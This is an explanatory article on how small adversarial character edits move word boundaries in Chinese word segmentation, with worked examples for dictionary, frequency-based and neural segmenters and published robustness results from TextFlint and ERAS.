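# Adversarial edits that change Chinese word segmentation

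## How Chinese text is divided into words, and what it means to attack the division

Chinese word segmentation is the task of dividing a string of Chinese characters into words. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program that works with words has to infer where each one begins and ends. An adversary can edit the text to cause errors in this step. Changing, adding or deleting one character may be enough to move a boundary, while a human reader notices little more than a typo. If another program uses the resulting words, for example to classify product reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the misplaced boundary may change its output too. Researchers disagree about how much of this risk remains when a model takes single characters, or frequent strings learned from data, as input instead of words.

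### Characters, words and the missing spaces

A Chinese character nearly always stands for one syllable and usually for one morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning (Sproat, Shih and colleagues, *A Stochastic Finite-State Word-Segmentation Algorithm for Chinese*). A word may have one character, like 人 ("person"), or several, like 电脑 ("computer"). In Old Chinese almost every word was a single character (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Parsing Through Boundaries in Chinese Word Segmentation*), so dividing text into words can hardly have been a problem. Modern Chinese forms much of its vocabulary by compounding, and the parts of a compound are often words on their own.

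The six characters 美国会不同意 can be read in two ways, depending on where the word boundaries fall. Divided as 美国 / 会 / 不同意, they mean "the US will not agree", because 美国 is "the US" and 会 is "will". Divided as 美 / 国会 / 不同意, they mean "the US Congress does not agree", because 国会 is "congress" and 美 alone can abbreviate "the US". A reader needs the surrounding text to tell which is meant.

The problem comes from the first three characters, which form an overlapping ambiguity, a string ABC in which both AB and BC are words, so the middle character could belong to either. People read many such strings without difficulty. *Word Segmentation for Asian Languages* (2024) gives the example 部分居民生活水平, "some residents' living standard", which divides as 部分 / 居民 / 生活 / 水平. The string also contains 分居 ("separation") and 民生 ("people's livelihood"), each of which crosses a true word boundary, but the rest of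 the phrase makes no sense if either is read as a word. A program makes a garden-path error when it picks such a word even though the rest of the sentence rules it out. *ERAS* (Li and Hao, 2024) applies this term to Chinese segmentation.

Xue (2003), in *Chinese Word Segmentation as Character Tagging*, argues that segmentation is difficult mainly because most characters can occupy several positions in a word, not because Chinese lacks spaces. If some characters always began words and others always ended them, finding the words would be trivial even without spaces. But 产 ("produce"), for example, begins 产生 ("to come up with"), ends 生产 ("to produce"), sits in the middle of 生产线 ("production line") and stands alone in 产小麦 ("to grow wheat"). This also explains why one edit can matter so much, since a new character can form different words with the characters on either side.

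A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, each with or without a word boundary, so there are 2^(n−1) possible divisions. Three characters allow four (ABC, A/BC, AB/C, A/B/C), the six characters above allow 32, and a sentence of twenty allows 524,288. Because this number grows exponentially, Cai and Zhao (2016), in *Neural Word Segmentation Learning for Chinese*, call it impractical to score every division of a sentence. Most of the divisions are nonsense. Words of more than four characters make up only 0.29% and 1.25% of two standard training corpora, and a dictionary eliminates most of the shorter strings.

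### Scoring a division

Researchers score a segmenter, the program that divides text into words, by comparing its output with a reference segmentation, the division that human annotators count as correct. *The Second International Chinese Word Segmentation Bakeoff* (Emerson, 2005) reports the measures that the field still uses. Precision (P) is the share of the segmenter's words that also appear, in the same place, in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that the segmenter found. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

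Suppose the reference is 美国 / 会 / 不同意 and a segmenter returns 美国 / 会 / 不 / 同意. Two of its four words are right, so precision is 2/4. It found two of the three reference words, so recall is 2/3, and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. If it instead returns 美 / 国会 / 不同意, moving one boundary by one character has made two words wrong. Only 不同意 matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3.

F1 is calculated from the number of correctly segmented words, regardless of how the errors affect meaning. Splitting 不同意 into "not" and "agree" preserves the meaning, whereas wrongly grouping 国会 ("congress") as a word changes who disagrees. Errors on rare strings also have little effect on an average over a large test set, so the near-perfect F1 scores of modern segmenters on standard benchmarks are weak evidence of how well they handle text written to mislead them.

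### Three ways to build a segmenter

Maximum matching is the simplest segmentation method. Starting at the beginning of the string, the program takes the longest dictionary word that fits, moves to the next character after that word and repeats. On 美国会不同意 it takes 美国 (assuming that the dictionary has no longer word starting there) and then 会, which gives "the US will not agree". It never checks whether 国会 ("Congress") is a word in the string. Emerson ran this rule on four corpora. F1 ranged from 0.833 to 0.933 with a dictionary drawn only from the training text, and from 0.982 to 0.991 with one drawn from the test text, which had no missing words. On ordinary text, most of the rule's mistakes therefore come from gaps in its dictionary and rarely from choosing the longest word, but this may not hold for text that an attacker has edited.

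Another method adds word frequencies to the dictionary. Sproat and colleagues weight each word by the negative logarithm of its estimated probability and choose the division into listed words with the lowest total weight, which is also the one with the highest product of probabilities. For 美国会, this means comparing P(美国) × P(会) with P(美) × P(国会). The popular open-source segmenter jieba works similarly, and its *README.md* explains a well-known failure in which the program splits the city name 台中 (Taichung) in two. The name is in the dictionary, but its recorded frequency is so low that P(台中) < P(台) × P(中). Single-word frequencies also don't reflect the grammar of the sentence.

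Character tagging divides text without looking words up. The program labels every character as the beginning of a word (B), the middle (M), the end (E) or a single-character word (S), and the boundaries follow from the labels. "The US will not agree" is B E S B M E; "the US Congress does not agree" is S B E B M E. Xue, who used different names for the four labels, trained a statistical model on about 237,000 words of hand-divided text and reached 95.01% precision and 94.94% recall. Most later systems kept the scheme and replaced the statistical model with neural networks. A tagger can use the neighbouring characters as evidence, and it can propose words that no dictionary lists, including some that do not exist. In practice, programs mix the methods. For example, jieba uses a tagger for stretches of text that its dictionary does not cover.

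### Models that take the divided text

What happens after segmentation depends on the input units of the next model, which may be a translator or a classifier (a program that assigns each text one of a few labels).

A word-based model turns each of the segmenter's words into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. It needs a separate vector for each different word, and Chinese has a very large number of rare words. Meng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?*, ran jieba over a standard corpus of 615,194 words and found 50,266 different ones, of which 24,458 occurred exactly once. A model learns little about a word from one occurrence, and developers usually limit the vocabulary. Any word left out is called an out-of-vocabulary word, and the model receives a shared "unknown" symbol in its place. A false boundary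 can therefore give a word-based model either a real but wrong word or a fragment it cannot identify.

A character-based model takes single characters as input, so it needs no segmenter and has a smaller vocabulary. In one translation experiment, Meng and colleagues used 27,500 Chinese words for the word-based system and 4,500 characters for the character-based one. A character-based model has no explicit word boundaries for an attacker to move, but it may learn to group characters internally, so an attack on segmentation may still be possible. Li and Hao distinguish explicit segmentation errors, in which a model outputs a false word, from implicit ones, in which it outputs no words but behaves as though the false word were there.

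Subword models process text as pieces, which are frequent strings that an algorithm has learned from data. *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* (2020) describes pieces that may be characters, words or whole phrases. The tokenizer, which divides text into these pieces, normally produces one division of a given text, called its canonical tokenization. Because the algorithm selects pieces by frequency, they need not match words, and an edit can change the pieces without moving the word boundaries a linguist would mark.

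### When two divisions are both right

Annotators disagree about what a word is, so whether a boundary is correct depends on the annotation standard. *Adversarial Multi-Criteria Learning for Chinese Word Segmentation* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2017), where "adversarial" refers to a training method and not an attack, compares two widely used corpora on the sentence 姚明进入总决赛, "Yao Ming reaches the final". The Penn Chinese Treebank divides it into 姚明 / 进入 / 总决赛. The Peking University corpus also separates the surname 姚 from the given name 明, and 总 ("overall") from 决赛 ("final"), which gives 姚 / 明 / 进入 / 总 / 决赛. A segmenter that followed the Peking standard perfectly would have a precision of 1/5, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.25 against the Penn reference.

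The differences add up over a longer text. Chen, Li and colleagues divided one collection of sentences using four schemes. The finest scheme produced 12,012 units, and the others produced between 10,703 and 10,890. The road name 中山南路 ("Zhongshan South Road") is one word in two of the schemes and three in the finest. The comparison has no shared gold standard, so it cannot show which scheme is correct.

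There are good linguistic reasons for this disagreement. 帮忙, "to help", looks like one word, but other words can come between its two characters, as in 帮他的忙, "to do him a favour", where 他的 means "his". According to the guidelines of the Penn Chinese Treebank, history also blurs the line between words and parts of words, because many single-character morphemes that could once stand alone no longer can, but older usage still influences the modern language. Gao et al. (2006), in *Chinese Word Segmentation*, conclude that each application should have its own standard. Shorter words suit search engines, for example, because they retrieve more documents.

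Untrained readers also disagree about where words begin and end. Sproat and colleagues asked six native speakers, three from Taiwan and three from the mainland, to divide the same 100 sentences by marking every place where one might plausibly pause when reading aloud. On a scale that averages precision and recall, the speakers agreed with one another at only 0.76, and a maximum-matching program agreed with them almost as well, at 0.73. Possible pauses define words only loosely, and trained annotators with a rulebook would presumably agree more.

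A changed division is therefore not always an error. Many disagreements between standards are about how finely to divide text. For example, 总 / 决赛 splits 总决赛 into smaller parts but keeps every boundary of the coarser division. 美 / 国会 and 美国 / 会 put the boundary in different places, so neither is a finer version of the other, and no standard could accept both for the same meaning. A fair test of an attack fixes one reference segmentation in advance and checks how the segmenter divided the sentence before the edit. Otherwise, it will count differences of convention as damage.

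### What makes an edit adversarial

*Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example in a form that suits Chinese. If a classifier F assigns the correct label to a text x, an adversarial example is an altered text x′ that satisfies certain constraints, above all keeping the meaning of x, but for which F(x′) ≠ F(x). The constraints are needed because replacing "good" with "bad" can turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, and a classifier that then changes its answer is correct. Human readers must therefore still give the altered text its original label.

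This condition is often easy to meet with pictures, because an attacker can alter an image imperceptibly. In text, readers can usually see even a small change, and replacing one word may alter the meaning drastically, as *TextBugger* (2018) points out. Researchers therefore ask people to judge the altered texts. For *HotFlip* (2017), an early attack on text classifiers, the median accuracy of human participants fell only from 87.49% on clean texts to 85.71% on altered ones, which suggests that most of the labels survived. Liu and colleagues had four volunteers rate, from 1 to 5, how consistent each altered text's label was with the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns against asking whether two sentences are "similar", since people may say yes to sentences that differ by a few words and mean different things. It proposes asking directly whether the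 meaning is preserved. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists four constraints from that work: preserved meaning, correct grammar, a limit on how many characters may differ, and the absence of anything suspicious. In Chinese, a wrong character with the right sound is unlikely to arouse suspicion, because people type by pronunciation and often make this mistake.

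Under this condition, 美国会不同意 would make a poor adversarial example, because readers may also divide it either way. The attacker needs a string that the program divides wrongly but that readers can divide correctly from context.

Such edits can split words or join them. A splitting edit makes a model place a boundary inside a word. Replacing 助 in 帮助 ("to help") with 住, which has the same sound, gives 帮住, which is not a dictionary word. A dictionary-based segmenter will probably cut it in two, while most readers will recognise the slip. A joining edit makes a model form a word across a true boundary. The sentence 警察用枪射杀了那个逃犯 means "police shot the escapee dead with a gun", with 枪 ("gun") and 射杀 ("to shoot dead") as separate words. If 射 is deleted, the sentence still means that police killed the escapee with a gun, but 枪 now stands next to 杀 ("to kill"), and 枪杀 is also a word, meaning "to kill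 by shooting". Xue uses this shorter sentence to show where maximum matching fails, because it takes 枪杀 as one word and leaves 用 ("with") without its object. The wrong choice in an overlapping ambiguity both splits and joins, since finding 国会 in 美国会 splits 美国 and joins 国 to 会.

An edit may also move a word boundary unintentionally. Liu and colleagues run jieba before they attack so that they replace whole words rather than parts of longer ones. But some of their replacements are characters with the same sound or a similar shape, which can easily produce a string that no dictionary contains, and a later segmenter may then divide it differently. If the classifier's label changes, the new boundary may be responsible, or the classifier may have lost a word it relied on. A high success rate for character swaps in general is therefore weak evidence about segmentation unless the experimenters also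 checked whether the boundaries moved. In an attack aimed at the boundary, the attacker chooses the edit for its effect on the division, for instance by looking for a character that will form a dictionary word with its neighbour.

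## How one changed character moves word boundaries

A character in the middle of a sentence belongs to several strings that might be words. If no word is longer than four characters, there are ten such strings: the character by itself, two strings of two characters, three of three and four of four. Substituting a different character changes all ten. Inserting a character breaks the six strings that spanned the insertion point and creates ten new ones, while deleting a character destroys ten and creates six. Swapping two neighbouring characters changes 14 strings. Very few of these strings are words, so a single edit usually adds or removes only one or two dictionary words. The boundaries move if the edit removes a word the segmenter had used or adds one that it now selects.

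*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit for testing language programs on altered text. The toolkit imitates English typing errors by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing letters at random. A random substitution in Chinese easily breaks the word it falls in, but it will rarely create a new word across a boundary. Someone has to choose the character to do that, as Gui and colleagues do with people's names.

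### A name that forms a word with its neighbour

Gui and colleagues give the example 我朝小明挥了挥手, "I waved at Xiao Ming", where 朝 means "at" or "towards". Replacing 小 with the surname 向 turns Xiao Ming into Xiang Ming (向明). But 朝 and 向 are now adjacent, and 朝向 is also a word for "towards". The rest of the sentence means the same as before, so they keep the old boundaries as the reference segmentation, with 朝 and 向明 as separate words.

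Suppose that a small dictionary lists every single character in these sentences, together with 小明, 朝向 and 挥手 ("to wave"). On the original sentence, maximum matching starts at 我, finds no longer word there and takes 我 alone. It takes 朝 alone too, because 朝小 is not a word. At 小 it finds 小明, and the rest follows:

我 / 朝 / 小明 / 挥 / 了 / 挥手

On the edited sentence it again takes 我. At 朝 it now finds the two-character word 朝向 and takes it, which leaves 明 on its own, since 明挥 is not a word. From 挥 onwards nothing changes:

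我 / 朝向 / 明 / 挥 / 了 / 挥手

The boundary after 朝 has moved one character to the right. That one move joins 朝 to 向 and splits the name.

Adding 向明 to the dictionary would not help, because the program has already used 向 in 朝向 before it can look for a word starting with 向. With the name added, a right-to-left version would succeed, since it would reach 向明 before 朝向. Without the name, it would take 明 and then 朝向, making the same mistake.

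The code for this edit in TextFlint searches for such accidents. It finds a personal name that forms a single word and looks at the one to five characters before it. If a word list contains a word made of those characters plus a surname, the code can put that surname into the sentence. It also looks for a new last character for the name that would form a word with up to four of the characters that follow. In the example, replacing 明 with 发 would give the nickname 小发, and 发 forms 发挥 ("to bring into play") with the next character. Maximum matching would then return 小 / 发挥. Li and Hao build their test strings on similar overlapping ambiguities.

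The code does not run a segmenter, so it cannot detect whether a boundary has moved. It also does not check whether people could read the sentence in a second way, as they arguably could with 我朝向明挥了挥手. A reader who has never heard of Xiang Ming might understand "I waved towards Ming", which is the division that counts as wrong. The full name is the more likely reading because calling someone by a single character is unusual in Mandarin, but the sentence alone does not rule out the other. The reference segmentation also depends on the Penn Chinese Treebank's convention for names, which the toolkit follows. Under the Peking University standard, the reference would be 朝 / 向 / 明.

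### The same edit in a frequency segmenter

The segmenter jieba processes the whole sentence before choosing any word. It first builds a graph in which every gap between characters is a point and every dictionary word is an arrow from the gap before it to the gap after it. Each path from the start of the sentence to the end is one possible division. It then picks the path with the highest product of word probabilities, and finally passes some leftover characters to a tagger.

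Dynamic programming finds the best path without listing all of them. Let B(i) be the highest product obtainable for the text from gap i to the end. At the end of the text B is 1. For every earlier gap,

B(i) = the largest value of P(w) × B(j), over all dictionary words w that run from gap i to gap j.

Working backwards from the end, the program calculates each B once and records which word gave it. (In practice it adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which gives the same winner.)

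The following counts per million words are invented for illustration: 朝 200, 向 3,000, 小 4,000, 明 150, 小明 50 and 朝向 20. Dividing each by a million gives its probability. The table covers only the three characters that matter, because the rest of the sentence would multiply every entry in a column by the same amount.

| Text still to divide | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Last character | 明: 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 明: 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
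| Last two characters | 小明: 5 × 10⁻⁵ (小 / 明: 6 × 10⁻⁷) | 向 / 明: 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All three | 朝 / 小明: 1 × 10⁻⁸ (朝 / 小 / 明: 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 朝向 / 明: 3 × 10⁻⁹ (朝 / 向 / 明: 9 × 10⁻¹¹) |

In the original text, the product for the correct division is about 83 times that of its rival. In the edited text, the product for the division with the false word 朝向 is about 33 times that of the division with 朝 / 向, even though 朝向 is much rarer than either 朝 or 向. Each extra word multiplies the product by another small number, so the method strongly favours divisions with fewer words. With these counts, the program would choose 朝向 over 朝 / 向 if the frequency of 朝向 were anything above 0.6 per million. If an edit makes neighbouring characters form a dictionary word, the program will therefore usually choose that word, unless another division has equally few words.

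Segmenters also misplace word boundaries without an attacker. The documentation of jieba includes the sentence 如果放到post中将出错, "if you put it in the post, it will go wrong". Here 中 means "in" and 将 means "will", but jieba joins them as 中将, "lieutenant general". The documentation shows how to lower the recorded frequency of 中将 until the two characters separate, though the program may then also separate them in a sentence about a lieutenant general.

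One could instead add 向明 to the dictionary, but the program would choose 朝 / 向明 over 朝向 / 明 only if the name's frequency were above 15 occurrences per million (3 × 10⁻⁹ divided by 2 × 10⁻⁴). If a user adds a word without giving a frequency, the program calculates one just high enough for the word to be chosen over its separate parts. For 向明 that is about 0.45 per million, which is too low to correct the error.

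In the last step, the program collects each run of neighbouring single-character words from the best path and passes it to its tagger, a simple statistical model called a hidden Markov model. The tagger can recover words that are missing from the dictionary, such as the documentation's example 杭研, part of a building's name. It cannot recover the new name in the edited sentence, because the best path has already put the surname 向 into 朝向, so 向 never reaches the tagger. If the new name were 王明, and neither 王明 nor 朝王 were in the dictionary, both characters of the name would remain single-character words and the tagger could join them.

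### Insertion, deletion and swapping

舒服 means "comfortable". Inserting an asterisk to make 舒*服 removes the word from the graph, because no dictionary word contains that symbol. Maximum matching and a frequency segmenter must both return 舒 / * / 服, however common 舒服 is. Most readers will still recognise the word, but they will also notice the asterisk. The edit may not affect a segmentation score at all. TextFlint's annotation rules treat punctuation as a separate word, so a perfect segmenter would also split 舒 from 服 under those rules, and the damage appears only in comparison with the original sentence.

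The split can also affect words further along. Left-to-right matching segments 这里舒服务必再来 ("it's comfortable here, be sure to come again", typed without a comma) as 这里 / 舒服 / 务必 / 再来, where 务必 means "be sure to". If an attacker inserts an asterisk between 舒 and 服, 服 combines with the next character to form 服务, the common word for "service". This breaks up 务必 as well as 舒服, and the result is 这里 / 舒 / * / 服务 / 必 / 再来. A program can undo this attack by deleting stray symbols before it segments the text, provided that it keeps the punctuation that separates real words.

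Insertions need not look like errors. Gui and colleagues also double one-character verbs, as in 看 and 看看, which both mean "to look".

Deletion brings together two characters that used to stand apart. 他从小就学画画 means "he has been learning to paint since he was little". It divides as 他 / 从小 / 就 / 学 / 画画, where 从小 is "since childhood", 学 is "to learn" and 就 is an adverb that stresses how early he began. The sentence still works without 就, but 小 now stands next to 学, and 小学 means "primary school". If the dictionary lists 从小, 小学 and 画画 along with the single characters, the two directions of matching disagree:

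- left to right: 他 / 从小 / 学 / 画画, "he has been learning to paint since he was little"
- right to left: 他 / 从 / 小学 / 画画, "he has been painting since primary school"

Guo's *Critical Tokenization and its Properties* gives an English equivalent: left-to-right matching divides the string "fundsand" as "funds and", while right-to-left matching divides it as "fund sand". Guo proves that neither procedure ever returns a division that only splits the words of another possible division further. Preferring long words therefore prevents needless splitting, but it does not settle whether 从小学 should be divided as 从小 / 学 or 从 / 小学. A segmenter can choose between them using word frequencies, by comparing P(从小) × P(学) with P(从) × P(小学), or using grammar or meaning.

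Neither choice is clearly a mistake here, though, because human readers can also understand the shortened sentence both ways. It is therefore as poor an adversarial example as 美国会不同意.

A fuller dictionary would also list 就学, "to attend school", and matching in either direction would then wrongly segment the unedited sentence as 从小 / 就学 / 画画. An experimenter who did not run the segmenter on the original sentence could mistake this error for an effect of the edit.

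Swapping two characters can break two words at once. 研究表明, "research shows", consists of 研究 and 表明. Exchanging the middle characters gives 研表究明, a spelling familiar from a Chinese internet joke about how easily people read scrambled text. Neither word remains intact, so a dictionary segmenter will probably return single characters. The correct segmentation is also hard to determine, because the characters of each intended word are no longer adjacent. A swap inside one word, such as 服舒 for 舒服, leaves the outer boundaries in place and is easier to score.

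### How far a change can spread

In the review without a comma, the insertion disturbed a word that began two characters after it. In dictionary-based segmenters, what Guo calls critical points limit such effects. A critical point is a gap where every possible division of the text has a boundary.

If the dictionary lists every character as a word, a gap is critical exactly when no dictionary word spans it, because every division must then break there. If a word does span the gap, keeping that word whole and dividing the rest into single characters leaves no boundary at the gap.

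Now take a gap p to the right of the edit that is critical in both the original and the edited text. Every division of either text consists of one division of the part before p and one of the part after it. In a word-frequency model, the probability of the whole is the product of the two:

P(whole) = P(part before p) × P(part after p)

The largest product therefore comes from choosing the best division of each part separately. The part after p is identical in both texts, so its best division is too (assuming the program breaks ties consistently). The same argument applies to the left of the edit. Any change in the division must therefore lie between the nearest gaps on either side of the edit that are critical in both texts. The same limit applies to maximum matching, which cannot take a word across such a gap either.

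An edit's effect stops at gaps that are critical, meaning no word crosses them, in both the original and the edited text. In 我朝小明挥了挥手, the gap after 朝 is critical, but changing 小 to 向 creates the word 朝向, which crosses it. The next gap is critical in the edited text, but 小明 crosses it in the original. The nearest gaps that are critical in both texts are those before 朝 and after 明, so the change cannot move word boundaries outside the three characters between them.

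Changes in word boundaries often stop before they reach the limit. If the best divisions of the original and edited texts share any boundary to the right of the edit, they agree from there on, because the best way to divide the remaining text does not depend on what came before.

In the worst case, one edit can move boundaries far from the changed character. In 部分居民生活水平, "some residents' living standard", every two adjacent characters form a dictionary word: 部分, 分居, 居民, 民生, 生活, 活水 ("running water") and 水平. Suppose that the dictionary has no words longer than two characters and an attacker deletes 部. Left-to-right matching then shifts every later boundary and returns 分居 / 民生 / 活水 / 平, roughly "separation / people's livelihood / running water / flat". Right-to-left matching still finds 水平, 生活 and 居民, because it starts at the end of the phrase, away from the deletion. A frequency segmenter would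 probably find them too, since they are everyday words and both segmentations have the same number of words.

Such chains seem to be uncommon. Guo reports that in a representative corpus, about 98% of the stretches between neighbouring critical points were already correct words, and the rest were generally very short. In most places, an edit to ordinary text should therefore disturb only the word it falls in and perhaps a neighbour. But the figure depends on a dictionary with no missing words, and an attacker can look for the remaining 2%.

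The final tagging step of jieba loosens the limit somewhat. The leftover characters after the name are 挥了 in the original sentence and 明挥了 in the edited one. The tagger may label the longer run differently and could even join 明 to 挥, although no dictionary word spans the boundary between them. A change can therefore continue through a run of single-character words until the best path reaches a longer word, here 挥手. Users can switch the tagger off, which restores the stricter limit but stops jieba from finding words that aren't in its dictionary.

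### Segmenters that use the surrounding text

The property that keeps an error local also prevents a dictionary-based segmenter from using distant evidence. If a string lies between two critical points, a word-frequency model divides it the same way wherever it occurs. *Chinese Word Segmentation by Classification of Characters* gives two sentences where this fails. In 不可以淡忘远在故乡的父母, "one cannot forget parents who are far away at home", the first three characters divide as 不 / 可以, "not / can". In 不可以营利为目的, "one must not have profit as one's aim", they divide as 不可 / 以, "must not / take". No word joins 以 to the next character in either sentence, so the model divides 不可以 the same way in both and gets at least one wrong.

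Ordinary text seldom presents this problem. In *One Tokenization per Source*, Guo observes that an ambiguous string almost always divides the same way throughout a single source. In the earlier paper, Guo also estimates that a program could resolve at least 90% of overlapping ambiguities and similar cases by memorising the usual division of each string. This helps explain why simple segmenters do well on standard tests. Memorised divisions are less reliable against an attacker, who can choose a name or a neighbouring word that makes the unusual division correct.

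A conditional random field (CRF) is a character tagger that scores a whole sequence of labels together. For each position i, it adds a score for how well the label fits the nearby characters and another for how well it follows the previous label:

score = sum over i of [f(label i, characters near i) + g(label i − 1, label i)]

Training sets both kinds of score, and the tagger returns the sequence with the highest total. In the edited sentence, the correct labels for 我朝向明 are S S B E, while the false word 朝向 would give S B E S. Three labels have to change together for the boundary to move, because the scores for neighbouring labels prevent a single-character word from coming right after a character that begins a longer word.

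Cai and Zhao describe taggers that use each character and the two on either side of it, so 向 directly affects the scores of five characters, from 我 to 挥. The tagger can therefore use the verb after the name as evidence, which is not possible with a table of word frequencies. If its training text contained many sentences with 朝, a person and a verb, it may label 向明 correctly even if the name never appeared there. But if 朝向 often appeared there as a word, the tagger is more likely to join 朝 and 向.

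A changed label can also influence labels beyond the window, because each label affects the score of the next. No dictionary gap forces this influence to stop. Once the best sequences for the two texts share a label outside the window, they agree on everything further from the edit, because the remaining scores are the same in both texts and only the shared label connects them to the labels nearer the edit. In practice the sequences probably share a label within a few characters, but the mathematics sets no fixed distance.

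Cai and Zhao's neural segmenter lacks even this stopping rule. It scores each new word using all the words before it, so a false word early in a sentence can affect the score of every later one. It also cannot use a CRF's efficient search, which requires that labels interact only with their neighbours. Instead, it keeps a limited number of the highest-scoring partial divisions as it moves through the sentence, and may discard the correct one before reaching the text that supports it.

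BERT is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text by predicting hidden parts of it. For each character, it calculates a vector that depends on every other character in the input. A BERT tagger turns these vectors into labels, so an edit can in principle change a label anywhere in the sentence. But the tagger can also use evidence that lies outside a small window. In 不可以营利为目的, the best clue is that 以 belongs with 为, three characters later, in a construction meaning "to take … as …". A window of two characters on either side of 以 ends just before 为, while BERT's input includes both characters.

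A tagger may not use the evidence available to it. In 我朝向明挥了挥手, it may label 向明 as a person's name following 朝, or it may label 朝向 as a single word, which it usually is. The architecture alone does not determine which, so Gui and colleagues tested trained segmenters on names chosen to create this ambiguity.

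## How often segmenters fail on misleading text

Trained segmenters make few mistakes on ordinary text. In *RethinkCWS*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained eight neural segmenters on each of seven corpora, and the best, which used BERT, reached F1 scores of about 96 to 98 out of 100. They then grouped the test words by properties such as length and frequency and calculated F1 for each group to find out which words remained hard.

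One of these properties is label consistency, the share of a string's occurrences in the training text that carry the same labels as the test word. If 图书馆 ("library") occurs ten times in the training text, seven times as a complete word (B M E) and three times as the start of a longer one (B M M), its consistency as a complete word is 0.7. A word that never occurs in the training text gets 0.

On all seven corpora, the BERT segmenter did much worse on long words and on words and characters with low consistency. The rank correlation between a group's word consistency and its F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.34 for word frequency. But BERT narrowed the differences between groups of different word consistency. The standard deviation of F1 across these groups was 6.2 points, about half that of a similar segmenter without BERT.

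On the Peking University corpus, BERT did worse than ELMo, an older network, on sentences dense with unseen words, such as 仰泳100米和400米 ("backstroke 100 m and 400 m"). Fu and colleagues suggest that such text offers too little context to help BERT.

New names and words whose characters usually belong to some other word have low consistency, so an attacker who adds them adds the words that segmenters handle worst. Overlapping ambiguities are a problem even in unedited text. *Span Labeling Approach for Vietnamese and Chinese Word Segmentation* (2021) identifies them as the crucial problem for two strong segmenters on three standard corpora.

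### Changed names, numbers, verbs and abbreviations

Gui and colleagues measured how five kinds of edit affect eight segmenters on text from the Penn Chinese Treebank. They swapped names (向明 for 小明), inserted long numbers, and replaced words with synonyms. They also doubled verbs, sometimes with other characters in between (看了一看 for 看, "look"), and wrote out abbreviations (中华人民共和国, "People's Republic of China", for 中国, "China").

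The table gives F1 before and after each edit. The starting scores within a row differ, presumably because each edit applies to only some of the sentences. The last five systems are neural.

| Segmenter | Name | Number | Verb | Abbreviation | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum matching, left to right | 82.1 → 78.4 | 83.6 → 79.9 | 82.0 → 78.1 | 84.3 → 79.1 | 84.0 → 79.3 |
| Maximum matching, right to left | 83.2 → 79.3 | 83.9 → 80.1 | 82.5 → 78.6 | 84.8 → 79.5 | 84.4 → 79.8 |
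| CRF | 93.8 → 91.7 | 93.3 → 89.3 | 91.1 → 87.3 | 94.2 → 87.8 | 93.5 → 92.0 |
| CWS-LSTM | 94.9 → 91.6 | 95.3 → 91.3 | 93.2 → 88.9 | 95.5 → 88.9 | 94.8 → 93.0 |
| Cai and Zhao | 95.0 → 91.3 | 94.1 → 86.4 | 92.4 → 87.9 | 94.9 → 91.0 | 94.0 → 92.9 |
| GreedyCWS | 95.2 → 91.7 | 94.0 → 86.8 | 93.3 → 88.5 | 94.8 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 93.1 |
| Sub-CWS | 95.7 → 92.9 | 96.9 → 92.3 | 94.0 → 89.3 | 96.5 → 89.5 | 96.2 → 94.8 |
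| MCCWS | 92.3 → 90.0 | 92.9 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 85.8 | 93.1 → 87.0 | 92.4 → 89.8 |
| Average | 91.5 → 88.4 | 91.8 → 86.9 | 89.8 → 85.6 | 92.3 → 86.4 | 91.7 → 89.3 |

Every segmenter lost accuracy under every edit. The average loss from changed names was only 3.2 points, but F1 covers the whole text and each edit affects just two or three words. In a 25-word sentence, dividing 朝 / 向明 as 朝向 / 明 makes two words wrong and lowers F1 by 8 points. If every sentence were that long and contained one changed name, a 3.2-point loss would mean that about 40% of the edits had succeeded.

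Writing out abbreviations caused the largest average loss, 5.8 points, but it is weaker evidence that segmenters misinterpret text. A segmenter that divides 中华人民共和国 into "China", "people" and "republic" gets no credit for the name and adds three wrong words to its output, although the parts still convey the meaning. Long numbers and doubled verbs raise the same problem. Differences in convention can easily lower scores this much even on unedited text. When Fu and colleagues trained a segmenter on one corpus and tested it on another, it lost between 2% and 16% of its F1, depending on the pair of corpora.

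The changed names come closest to an attack on word boundaries, but a name can also be hard to segment because it is new. Gui and colleagues did not compare the misleading names with equally unfamiliar names that don't form words with the characters next to them. They had three native speakers rate edited texts for plausibility and grammar, but neither rating shows whether readers still divide the sentences into the same words.

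An attacker who could try several names on the segmenter and keep one that worked would succeed more often than the table shows, because the toolkit does not select names this way.

### Sentences with and without an ambiguity

ERAS, the test set that Li and Hao published in October 2024, provides the missing comparison by pairing each misleading sentence with a control sentence that lacks the ambiguity. One test sentence is 学生留心机处理友人, "the student treats his friends with guile". The correct division has 留 ("with") and 心机 ("guile") as separate words. But 留心 is also a word, meaning "take note of", and a segmenter that groups those two characters leaves 机 ("machine") as a separate word, which makes the sentence ungrammatical. The control sentence replaces 心机 with 计谋 ("shrewdness"), which has a similar meaning but whose first character forms no word with 留.

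To build the set, Li and Hao searched a dictionary that rates words by sentiment for pairs of the form AB and BC, where each letter is one character. They kept pairs whose words had different ratings, because they also planned to test sentiment classifiers. For each pair, they tried to write one sentence in which AB was the real word and another in which BC was. They discarded pairs for which they couldn't write both sentences, and sentences whose real word was neutral.

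The 39 remaining sentences became templates, with gaps for such things as people, objects and verbs. BERT filled the gaps with words from prepared lists, using only those to which it gave a high probability in that position. This produced 203,944 pairs of test and control sentences.

Five native speakers then ranked a sample of the sentences by positivity, but did not mark word boundaries. In 81.5% of the pairs, the test and control sentences received the same rank, so most readers probably understood the test sentences as intended.

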